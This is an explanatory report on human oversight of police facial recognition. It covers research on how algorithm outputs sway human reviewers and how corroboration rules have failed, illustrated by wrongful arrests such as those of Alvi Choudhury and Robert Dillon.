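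Real reviewers could do better or worse than this. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs in each group, and trained staff would probably reject more of them. But the study's photographs came from only about 2,000 people, whereas a national database contains closer lookalikes, and police often work from a bad picture.

It is also unclear whether reviewers reduce the software's racial bias or add to it. People are usually worse at matching faces from an ethnic group other than their own. In the candidate-list test, however, participants got 52% right with non-white faces and 48% with white ones. White and colleagues suggest this was because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white lookalikes to choose from. If so, a reviewer's accuracy with each group depends partly on whose pictures are in the database.

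### Whether reviewers judge for themselves

A police reviewer knows that the software has selected the faces on the screen. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this kind of knowledge affects people's judgements. They recruited 376 volunteers, excluded 33 who failed a simple check with celebrity faces, and asked the rest to judge 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had already judged the pair to be "same person" or "different people". Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half.

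| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

A label could have this effect by distracting people, so that they see fewer of the differences between the faces, or by changing how alike two faces must look before they answer "same". Howard and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a standard method for distinguishing how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much likeness they required. Labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

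A reviewer is partly right to follow an accurate program, because its result is evidence. But the agency makes a mistake if it then treats the reviewer's opinion as a separate check. If the software matches a suspect and an officer agrees, the case file appears to contain two findings, but the officer may have agreed partly because of the software. *A Forensic Without the Science*, a report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, warns that the algorithm and the human reviewer may each compound the other's mistakes.

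The software's influence also grows when the faces are harder to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm's decision swayed people more when the faces were masked. This is a problem for police work, because a reviewer most needs to be sceptical of a match when the suspect's face is partly hidden.

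Search software may also show a similarity score and personal details for each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of both on 149 members of the public. In each of two mock searches, participants compared a real surveillance picture of a suspect with three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates online and presumed they were all innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

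In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the top score as most like the suspect, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the scores did not affect whom they picked, as each candidate received about a third of the choices. In the other search, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison during the crime, and one as a military veteran. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the one with the convictions, 26% the one who had been in prison and 23% the veteran.

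A suspect's record of similar crimes is relevant to who committed a robbery, but not to whether two pictures show the same face. If the record influences the face comparison and the detective then cites both the comparison and the record, the detective has counted the record twice.

The experiment can't show that personal details matter more than scores, because the candidates in the search with scores were all white and those in the search with personal details were all Black. Participants also paid little attention, which probably weakened the effects. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item quiz about what they had just seen. The most worrying result may be that, with no right answer available, 74% of participants picked an innocent person in one search and 57% did in the other.

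### Time, authority and testing

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge 78 pairs of faces, shown for two, five or ten seconds. After answering, the participants saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

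The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. In total, they switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. They changed their answers more often after looking for two seconds than after looking for ten. The shorter time didn't clearly make them accept more of the system's errors, but each person saw only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

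A reviewer adds nothing when the software is right, so the test of this safeguard is how many of the software's errors the reviewer catches. Participants would have scored 92.3% overall if they had accepted every verdict, but that alone is not enough reason for an agency to drop the reviewer. In this experiment, participants used the software well to correct their own mistakes, but they became less accurate on the pairs it got wrong after seeing its verdict.

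Better software may make mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies of photo-ID checks in which people missed a larger share of the mismatches when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right also gets used to agreeing with it. However, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that software can help people spot rare mismatches, though it can also bias them.

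British operators have the formal authority to reject every candidate, but effective oversight requires more than authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier work, says the overseer must also know enough to recognise an error, be in a fit state to work, and be motivated to do the job properly. In the study, small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A police reviewer with a long candidate list and a queue of searches has a similar problem.

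The assumption that agencies have tested their reviewers has the least support. A 2023 US government audit, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training is also a poor substitute for testing. White and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the existing training guidelines and that some recommended methods did not improve accuracy. Reviewers learn little from experience unless they find out which of their decisions were wrong, and a reviewer who rejects the right face may never be told.

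### What specialists can do

The case for human review is much stronger when reviewers are specialists. The facial examiners in the passport study, who compare faces in detail for much of the workday, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary review staff. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to choose a wrong one, which is the mistake that leads to a wrongful arrest.

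Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, do at least as well as examiners. Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave seven of them the same candidate-list test. They scored 76%, examiners 69% and students 46%. On a difficult test with single pairs of images that also showed people's bodies, super-recognisers scored 97%, examiners 90% and students 82%. The gaps between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

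Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. Examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. An investigator may therefore learn more from an examiner's report about how strong the resemblance is.

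Nobody knows how much of the examiners' advantage comes from talent and how much from training, feedback or working with skilled colleagues. The samples are tiny, and even the examiners got between a quarter and a third of the candidate lists wrong. A police force that sends every match to an examiner would avoid many errors, but it would still need other evidence before making an arrest.

### Combining a person's judgement with the software's

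A person and an algorithm can be more accurate together than either is alone, as long as they judge separately. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used ratings that 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners, had given to 84 pairs of faces, from "sure they are the same" to "sure they are different". The researchers converted the software's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings. Averaging helps because people and software make partly different mistakes. If the software is badly wrong about a pair and the person is not, the average is closer to the right answer than the software's score.

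The researchers measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfect. The software alone scored 0.947. Averaging its answers with those of each of the 73 people gave a mean of 0.962, but about a quarter of these pairs did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 0.874. The benefit depended on how close the person and the software were in ability. People who scored up to 0.092 below the software, or at least 0.855, still improved the result, while most people below that level made it worse. When the researchers included only people who scored at least 0.855, and otherwise used the software's answer alone, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result was below 0.947.

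A second test, with 184 people and different software, showed the same pattern, with a wider useful range of 0.188. These cut-offs are not ready for police use, because the researchers chose each one for working best on the people they were studying, and neither test used candidate lists from police searches. With stronger software, fewer people would probably be close enough to it in ability to help. The more secure finding is that a weaker judge can still improve on a better one, though an agency has to test both its reviewers and its software to know whether the reviewers are good enough.

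### Which changes to the review help

Choosing reviewers by their test results is probably the best-supported change. The passport officers' scores ran from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service, so a force that picks reviewers by seniority loses a lot of accuracy. White and colleagues suggest building tests into the software itself, so that staff regularly do searches with a known answer. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who had died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one has certainly made a mistake, whereas an error in an ordinary search might never be discovered.

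A second reviewer also helps, if the two work independently. In the test with 184 people, the average person scored 0.80 alone, while randomly chosen pairs scored 0.87 when Phillips and colleagues averaged their ratings. Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification, in which the second reviewer does not know what the first decided. Howard's results support this, because a label from another person swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer. However, both reviewers see the same two pictures, so a close enough lookalike may still fool them both.

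Withholding candidates' criminal records from the person who compares the faces has almost no drawback, since the investigating officer can consider them later. The evidence for hiding similarity scores is weaker. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces, modelled on the system that Italian police use. Some saw a similarity percentage beside each face, some saw the percentages but were told to ignore them, and some saw none. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions.

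The percentages may have affected participants who viewed the faces one at a time. When the target wasn't on the list, they picked somebody anyway 24% of the time without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% with percentages and an instruction to ignore them. The other layouts had no comparable rise, and each group had only 20 people, so this may be chance. But it gives no reason to think that telling reviewers to ignore a score works. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which on-screen labels also swayed people who had been told to disregard them.

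The order of the candidate list may also influence reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers secretly shuffled the results of fingerprint searches. Professional examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top. Shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores would remove this cue. The scores can be strong evidence, and somebody else can still combine them with the reviewer's rating afterwards.

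Asking reviewers to answer before they see the software's score is sensible, but the score can still sway them. Hua's participants all answered first, and still gave up right answers when the system gave a different one. The main advantage of answering first is that it leaves a record. If a reviewer writes "probably different" and changes it to "same" after seeing a high score, a supervisor or a defence lawyer can find out why.

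Police forces should be careful about applying witness line-up rules to facial recognition searches. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing candidates one at a time, as some police do with witnesses, to stop reviewers from simply choosing the closest face. But in the face searches Naser and colleagues tested, participants were right 67% of the time when they saw the faces together and 57% when they saw them one at a time. The difference may arise because a reviewer can look at the suspect's picture again, while a witness has to rely on memory.

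### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles away, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was at home in Southampton. The burglary took place in Milton Keynes, and Thames Valley Police had run a CCTV picture of the burglar through facial recognition before asking the neighbouring Hampshire force to make the arrest.

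Choudhury offered the officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. He waited in a cell for about ten hours for Thames Valley officers to come and question him. He recalls in Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* that when they showed him the picture of the burglar, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and they laughed at how little it did. He says they told him they had known before the interview that he was the wrong man. Police released him without charge at about 2 a.m.

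The force has given two explanations. In a letter to Choudhury, it accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". In a later report, *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, the force apologised for the distress but attributed the arrest to the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that he matched the man on CCTV. It denied racial profiling.

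Both explanations could be true. The software proposed a young Asian man, who belonged to groups for which the laboratory had found high rates of false matches, and officers then looked at the pictures and agreed. By the force's own account, the human check took place and failed. This happened five weeks after the government announced that police had reissued their training and guidance to prevent bias in the algorithm from affecting investigations.

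The mistake may have been easier to make from photographs than it seemed in the interview room. The police picture of Choudhury was more than four years old, so the reviewers were comparing the burglar with a younger Choudhury. But they should have known the picture's age and allowed for it. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Iain Gould, argues that they saw only a broad racial resemblance and ignored warning signs such as the distance and his lack of convictions. Gould represents him in a claim for damages, so this is one side's account. A single case also can't show how often reviewers make such mistakes.

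Choudhury's picture was on the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. Police took another photograph of him in January, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

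## The rule that a match is only a lead

British police are supposed to seek corroboration before acting on any match, and many American departments have a similar rule. This rule is the main organisational safeguard against a wrong match, because it should protect an innocent person even after both the software and the reviewer have made a mistake. In Alvi Choudhury's case, officers could probably have checked his alibi with a phone call or two.

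The police department in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, has a typical version of this rule. Its general order describes results from the state's face search system as "strictly investigative leads to assist with subject identification and/or verification", according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over one of the department's arrests. Officers must act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the results. In St Louis, the policy warned officers that face search results were "nonscientific" and should not be the only basis for a decision, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Detectives in both places still arrested people when little more than a resemblance connected them to the crime.

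### From a match to a warrant

An investigative lead is a reason to look into a person, not evidence that the person did anything. American police need probable cause, a reasonable basis, to make an arrest. To get there from a lead, an investigator has to find supporting evidence that doesn't depend on the face match. Probable cause is a lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction, and the US Supreme Court has declined to express it as a percentage.

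The lead-only rule treats every match as weak evidence because a detective working from a still of CCTV footage rarely knows how likely a particular match is to be right. The rule is therefore sometimes stricter than the accuracy of a match alone would justify. When the photographs are clear, a candidate with a very high score can be almost certain to be the right person, which would seem more than enough for probable cause.

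Even a correct match shows only who is in the picture. In July 2024, Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly recognised him in footage from the bank, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had gone there to cash a genuine cheque for $1,500. According to his lawyer, police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

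One test of whether evidence corroborates a match is how likely that evidence would be if the candidate were an innocent lookalike. Phone records that place the candidate at the scene add a lot, because an innocent lookalike would almost never have been there. A second officer's opinion that the faces look alike adds little, since the officer would probably say the same of an innocent lookalike.

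Before asking for a warrant, an investigator with a match should therefore:

1. Find out how good the probe image was, how many candidates the search returned and how they scored.
2. Look for anything that would rule the candidate out, such as an alibi, a scar or somebody else's fingerprints.
3. Keep pursuing evidence about the offender that has nothing to do with the candidate, such as payment records.
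4. Look for evidence that the candidate was at the scene or had something to do with the crime.
5. Tell the prosecutor and the judge what all these checks found, including anything in the candidate's favour.

### What the Washington Post found

The best evidence on whether American police follow the rule comes from the Post's January 2025 investigation. Its reporters used contracts, media reports and records requests to find departments that use facial recognition, then asked for records of cases in which the technology had led to arrests.

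| Departments | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified as using facial recognition | 75 |
| Shared records of cases that led to arrests | 40 |
| Gave enough detail to show whether officers had sought corroboration | 23 |
| Had arrested suspects without any independent evidence | 15 |

The 15 departments were in 12 states, and most had a policy that required corroboration. Officers often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a photo line-up to a witness, according to *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the investigation. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report and wrote in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

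The 15 are 65% of the 23 departments that the Post could judge. This is a share of departments, not of arrests, and a department could be among the 15 because of a few arrests or many. The 23 are not a random sample. Departments that keep detailed records and hand them over may be more careful than others, which would make the true share of rule-breaking departments higher. But reporters found departments partly through media coverage, which may have led them to more departments with problems and would make the true share lower. The safest reading is that at least 15 of the 75 departments, or one in five, had made arrests without corroboration.

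Police may arrest the right person even without corroboration. In Florence, Kentucky, records showed four cases in which police arrested people without independent corroboration. One of the four pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a Florence detective, blames one detective's lapse, but four such cases suggest that the department's practice conflicted with its policy.

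The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the officers, telling the Post that they must be free to use "common sense and available methods". Police can reasonably identify people they know by sight, but the officers in these cases were comparing strangers, a task on which people often make mistakes.

The Post also described eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, reports that police had not checked alibis in six of the cases or collected key evidence in five. They had ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. The Post concluded that basic police work would probably have cleared most of the eight before their arrest.

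Most departments declined to answer the Post's questions. Some denied arresting anyone based on AI alone but would not provide documents to support this. St Louis County police said that they train officers to find independent evidence and that a supervisor must review cases in which facial recognition contributes to an arrest.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon's lawsuit gives an unusually detailed account of how a match led to an arrest in a department whose rules treat a match as only a lead. The account gives only Dillon's side, and some of it is what his lawyers believe happened, without documents to prove it.

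Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and the man left. The next morning an officer viewed the security footage and took two photographs of the screen with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that these photographs, rather than the video file, were later used in the face search. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

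The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a "regular customer" she had seen several times. The investigator searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender register without finding a suspect, then sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied. According to the investigator's notes, a facial recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

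Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search returned, or warn that the result was only a lead. They found no sign that the investigator asked.

The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon. As Dillon remembers the call, he said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, described a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and offered to cooperate. The investigator replied, "I'm convinced it's you." The case file contains no record of the call.

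In January the investigator asked for a search of licence plate reader records. Neither of Dillon's two vehicles had passed a reader anywhere in the county on the day of the incident or the day before or after. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The complaint mentions only the manager, but Action News Jax, a local television station, cites the police report as saying that two witnesses picked him.

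The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024 the investigator applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The complaint contrasts what the investigator knew with what he told the judge:

| What the investigator knew | What the warrant application said, according to Dillon |
|---|---|
| The manager had called the man a regular customer | Nothing |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Nothing |
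| Plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles | Nothing |
| Dillon had denied it and described a prominent scar | Nothing |
| The pictures were of poor quality | They had produced "a 93% match on facial features" |
| The manager was busy and had not seen or heard everything the man did | She gave a description similar to the victim's |
| The department's policy treated a match only as a lead | Nothing |

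A rough calculation shows how much these omissions mattered. Suppose the match alone gave Dillon an even chance of being the man, and the manager's choice multiplied those odds by ten. The odds would then be 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, and a judge who saw only those two facts might reasonably sign the warrant.

Dillon lived outside the Jacksonville area, which lowers the odds that he was the man. Perhaps 95% of innocent lookalikes in a statewide database live outside the area, but only 1% of the restaurant's regular customers do, so his address divides the odds by 95. If plate readers would have recorded a visiting driver half the time, the lack of any record of his car halves the odds. They are now 1 to 19, or a 5% chance that Dillon was the man. The inputs are guesses, but the address would outweigh the match on almost any plausible figures.

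A deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August, in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, citing a local news report, says Dillon had sent prosecutors text messages showing he had an ordinary day at work on the date of the crime. He had offered to cooperate eight months before the arrest, so the investigator could have asked for those messages then.

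The agencies have responded differently. Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that it was "solely their decision" whether to proceed. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police also denied the match was the only reason for the arrest, since witnesses had picked Dillon from similar photographs. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if someone brought him a face match as probable cause, he "would probably kick you out of my office".

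The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face search system, was also a defendant in the original lawsuit but not in the version filed in July 2026. The office called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false" and said liability lay solely with any officer who treated a result as probable cause (Hipos and Yu, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*).

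### Why the rule did not prevent the arrest

The investigator may not have technically broken his department's rule, which barred him from acting "solely" on a match. He had a match and a witness. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably take a photo line-up to be the "agency's own identity determination" that the general order called for. The order did not define corroboration, set a minimum picture quality, require a supervisor's review, or specify what officers should disclose to a judge.

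The rule that a match is only a lead forbids officers from treating a match as proof of identity, but it doesn't require them to take any particular step. A supervisor can't easily tell from a file how heavily an officer relied on a match, but can see whether it contains phone records or a checked alibi. Some places have therefore made the rule more specific. When Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, it agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant. Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

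Even a specific rule needs somebody to enforce it. Dillon's lawyers allege that no supervisor in Jacksonville Beach reviewed the match, the line-up or the warrant application, and that the department did not investigate the mistake or retrain its officers. Biometric Update, citing Wired, reports that nobody audits Florida's shared system for misuse. The Post found that few departments keep records of their searches, so in most places a supervisor would have little to check.

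Without checks, officers may also come to see the rule as a formality. If uncorroborated matches are right 80% of the time, a detective who never corroborates them will usually arrest the right person, and do so sooner than a careful colleague. Guilty suspects have little reason to raise the missing evidence if they never learn of the face search. The detective may therefore see many successes before the first public failure.

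Officers can also agree with the rule and still not follow it. Christopher Gatlin was jailed in St Louis after a face search using a picture of a hooded face. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, the lead detective said he did not believe that a surveillance still, a face search and the line-up that followed were a reliable way to identify a suspect.

A match also changes which evidence the police look for. Before 15 December, the Jacksonville Beach investigation was about an unknown man who ate regularly at a restaurant. After that date, every recorded step was about Dillon. His lawyers believe the man ordered through an app, because he never ordered at the counter, and that the order would have been tied to a phone number, email address or payment method. They also believe footage from his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. The order records or the footage could have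 identified the man, but the lawyers say the police never sought either.

The plate search was a real test because its result could have counted for or against Dillon. The investigator left that result out of the warrant application. If police report plate reader hits but omit misses, a judge will see only incriminating results, even when the suspect is innocent.

Each of the agencies involved could assume that another would do the checking. The sheriff's office supplied a result for the local police to investigate. The local police pointed to the State Attorney. When Dillon protested his innocence, the deputy who arrested him replied that it was "all Jacksonville". Michigan divides the work similarly. A state examiner picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates, and the state police say they rely on investigators to corroborate such leads.

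Publicity did not prevent a similar arrest in Jacksonville either. Action News Jax first reported on Dillon's arrest in July 2025, and Sheriff Waters made his remark about kicking people out of his office that year. In March 2026, according to Dillon's complaint, an investigation by the sheriff's office led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson over a car theft after an "85% match" and a photo line-up. Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

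### The argument that bad policing is to blame

Defenders of facial recognition can accept almost all the facts of these cases and still conclude that the software is not the problem. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the Post's investigation exposed failures by police. It considers the software, if anything, "too good at its job", because it finds people who resemble the suspect and officers then skip the work that would rule them out. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, says in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) that proper care in seeking a warrant can eliminate the problem, and that she expects fewer mistaken arrests as agencies become more diligent.

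There is good evidence for this view. Police jailed people on mistaken identifications long before they had the software. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 cases since 1989 in which a mistaken witness contributed to the conviction of someone later exonerated, more than a quarter of its total. Facial recognition could not have contributed to the older cases. In Vernau's case, people were wrong even though the software was right.

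Investigators can also use matches properly. Police credit facial recognition with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators also gathered much other evidence, including phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. A ban on facial recognition would have denied them some useful leads.

The number of known wrongful arrests is also small. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put it at 15 across the United States. Clearview AI, one of the main suppliers, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools. If each ran one search a week for a year, they would run about 161,000 searches, and there would be fewer than one known wrongful arrest for every 10,000 searches. The real number of searches over several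 years could be much higher.

Ordinary police work could have prevented most of these arrests, as the software's defenders say, but the software still made poor investigations much more dangerous to innocent people, because a search can always supply a plausible suspect. The Jacksonville Beach investigator had no suspect before the face search. The search gave him the name of someone from the other end of the state who resembled the offender, along with a high match percentage.

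A police chief must also decide whether to give the software to the department's current officers, who may be overworked or careless. The same Biometric Update article concedes that human behaviour is much harder to regulate than algorithms and that people are more likely to skip a step. If so, a chief should not make a human step that nobody checks the main protection against a wrong match. Someone can therefore blame the police and still support restricting the software until the department can show that its officers corroborate matches.

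### Why nobody knows how often it happens

The number of known cases is uncertain. As of January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people, and by June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15. News4JAX attributes a figure of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers, but their complaint gives 15 and names most of the people. Osorio is not among those named, so the total may be higher than 15. The counts also use different definitions, since the Post includes Vernau but the complaint counts only arrests that followed an incorrect result.

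Many cases take a long time to become public. Dillon's complaint lists six other arrests that came to light after his own, including Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman arrested at the request of police in North Dakota. The delay ranged from four months to nearly five years. The longest was for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident whose June 2021 arrest became public in April 2026. Other wrongful arrests from those years may still be unknown.

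Some cases may never come to light, because suspects often don't know that police used facial recognition. The Post had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, Biometric Update reports. When the Post published its later findings, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. In their complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified". An innocent defendant who reads that has no obvious reason to ask about a candidate list, and may accept a plea deal to get out of jail.

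The true error rate could also be lower than the known cases suggest. News outlets report wrongful arrests more readily than correct ones, and nobody has counted the correct ones. Many of the people whom the 15 departments arrested without corroboration were probably guilty. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested the technology's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

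The share of arrests that were wrong is very uncertain, as two invented examples show. If face searches have led to 100,000 arrests and the 15 known mistakes are the only ones, then 0.015% of the arrests were wrong. If they have led to 10,000 arrests and only one mistake in 100 has become public, then 1,500 were wrong, or 15%. To narrow that range, researchers would need to know how many searches led to an arrest and how each case ended, but few departments keep such records.

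## When a second check only repeats the first

A later check can test a face match only if it is at least partly independent of the search that produced the match. When police arrested Robert Dillon, they had a face match and an identification from a witness who was certain. The identification added less support than it seemed to, because software had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect. In Dillon's lawsuit, the ACLU accuses the officers of having "built a case to confirm" the match instead of testing it.

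### How independence affects the number of errors

A second check is independent of the first if it catches the errors the first missed as often as it catches any others. Suppose software wrongly matches 1,000 innocent people, and each of two checks catches 80% of such errors. The first check leaves 200 of them under suspicion. An independent second check clears 160 of those, leaving 40. If the second checker merely copies the first, all 200 remain under suspicion.

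Many second checks fall somewhere between these extremes. In general,

share of errors that survive = m × c

where m is the share of errors the first check misses, and c is the share of those missed errors that the second check misses too. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first half the time and judges properly the other half. Then c is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, and 12% of the errors survive. That is three times as many as with an independent reviewer.

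Researchers recommend testing reviewers with searches whose answers are already known, and a police force could use the same tests to estimate c. Two good reviewers will agree on most cases because both are right, so frequent agreement is not in itself a warning sign.

Two reviewers can make the same mistake even if they have never spoken and neither copies the other, because a lookalike can fool them both. To catch that mistake, the second check has to use different information from the first.

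### Line-ups after a face search

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among those of people the police know to be innocent, called fillers. The procedure works best when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to their looks. If officers suspect a man because his car was near the crime, he would resemble the culprit only by coincidence if he were innocent, so a witness who picks him adds new information. After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit, so a witness with an honest but imperfect memory may well pick him even if he is innocent.

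Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 60% of witnesses pick the culprit from six photographs when the culprit is included, and half pick somebody when the culprit isn't. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do would receive a sixth of those mistaken picks, but suppose one who is the only good likeness would receive four-fifths.

| | Suspect found through other evidence | Suspect found through a face search |
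|---|---|---|
| Chance that the witness picks him if he is guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | 8% | 40% |
| Effect of a pick on the odds of guilt | Multiplies them by about 7 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| Probability of guilt after a pick, starting from 50% | 88% | 60% |

The same choice is much weaker evidence after a face search, even though the witness is equally good in both columns. The earlier estimate for Dillon assumed that the restaurant manager's choice multiplied the odds by ten, so it favoured the police. Officers could reduce this difference by using fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, but a witness would then also find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect.

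Witnesses make many mistakes even without a face search. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* cites a study in which about 37% of witnesses picked a filler, someone in the lineup known to be innocent. Lookalikes are even harder to tell apart, and a face search is designed to find them. Richard Jones was convicted of armed robbery in 2000 after a witness identified him, and he spent nearly two decades in prison. Other prisoners kept telling him that he looked like a man called Ricky, who had lived at an address connected to the crime. When the witness saw photographs of the two men side by side, they admitted they could not tell them apart.

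Sometimes the person who views the line-up did not witness the crime. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and children on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Press's New Yorker article *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* describes this as the first publicly known wrongful arrest in which facial recognition played a prominent role. A state police analyst had run a facial recognition search using a poor surveillance still. Williams's photo from an expired driving licence came ninth on the candidate list, and the analyst chose it after comparing features such as the shape of the nostrils.

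Detroit police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and had never seen Williams in person, but had watched the surveillance video. The line-up therefore repeated the analyst's comparison of a face on video with a photograph, and added no eyewitness evidence. Nobody checked the location data on Williams's phone. The police realised their mistake when Williams held the shoplifter's picture next to his own face.

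The state police had run two further searches, which came closer to being independent checks. One returned 243 candidates, none of them Williams, and the other, of an FBI database, returned no candidates. The original database also contained more recent photographs of Williams, but the software had not proposed them. These results should have lowered the analyst's confidence, although they did not prove Williams innocent, because such a poor image could also have led the software to miss the right man. Williams learned of the two failed searches only because he sued.

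In Porcha Woodruff's case, a witness to the crime did view the line-up. Detroit police included Woodruff in 2023 after a face search in a carjacking investigation, and the witness picked her. The victim had indicated that the carjacker was not pregnant, but officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in front of her children. She spent 11 hours in jail, and prosecutors took a month to drop the case.

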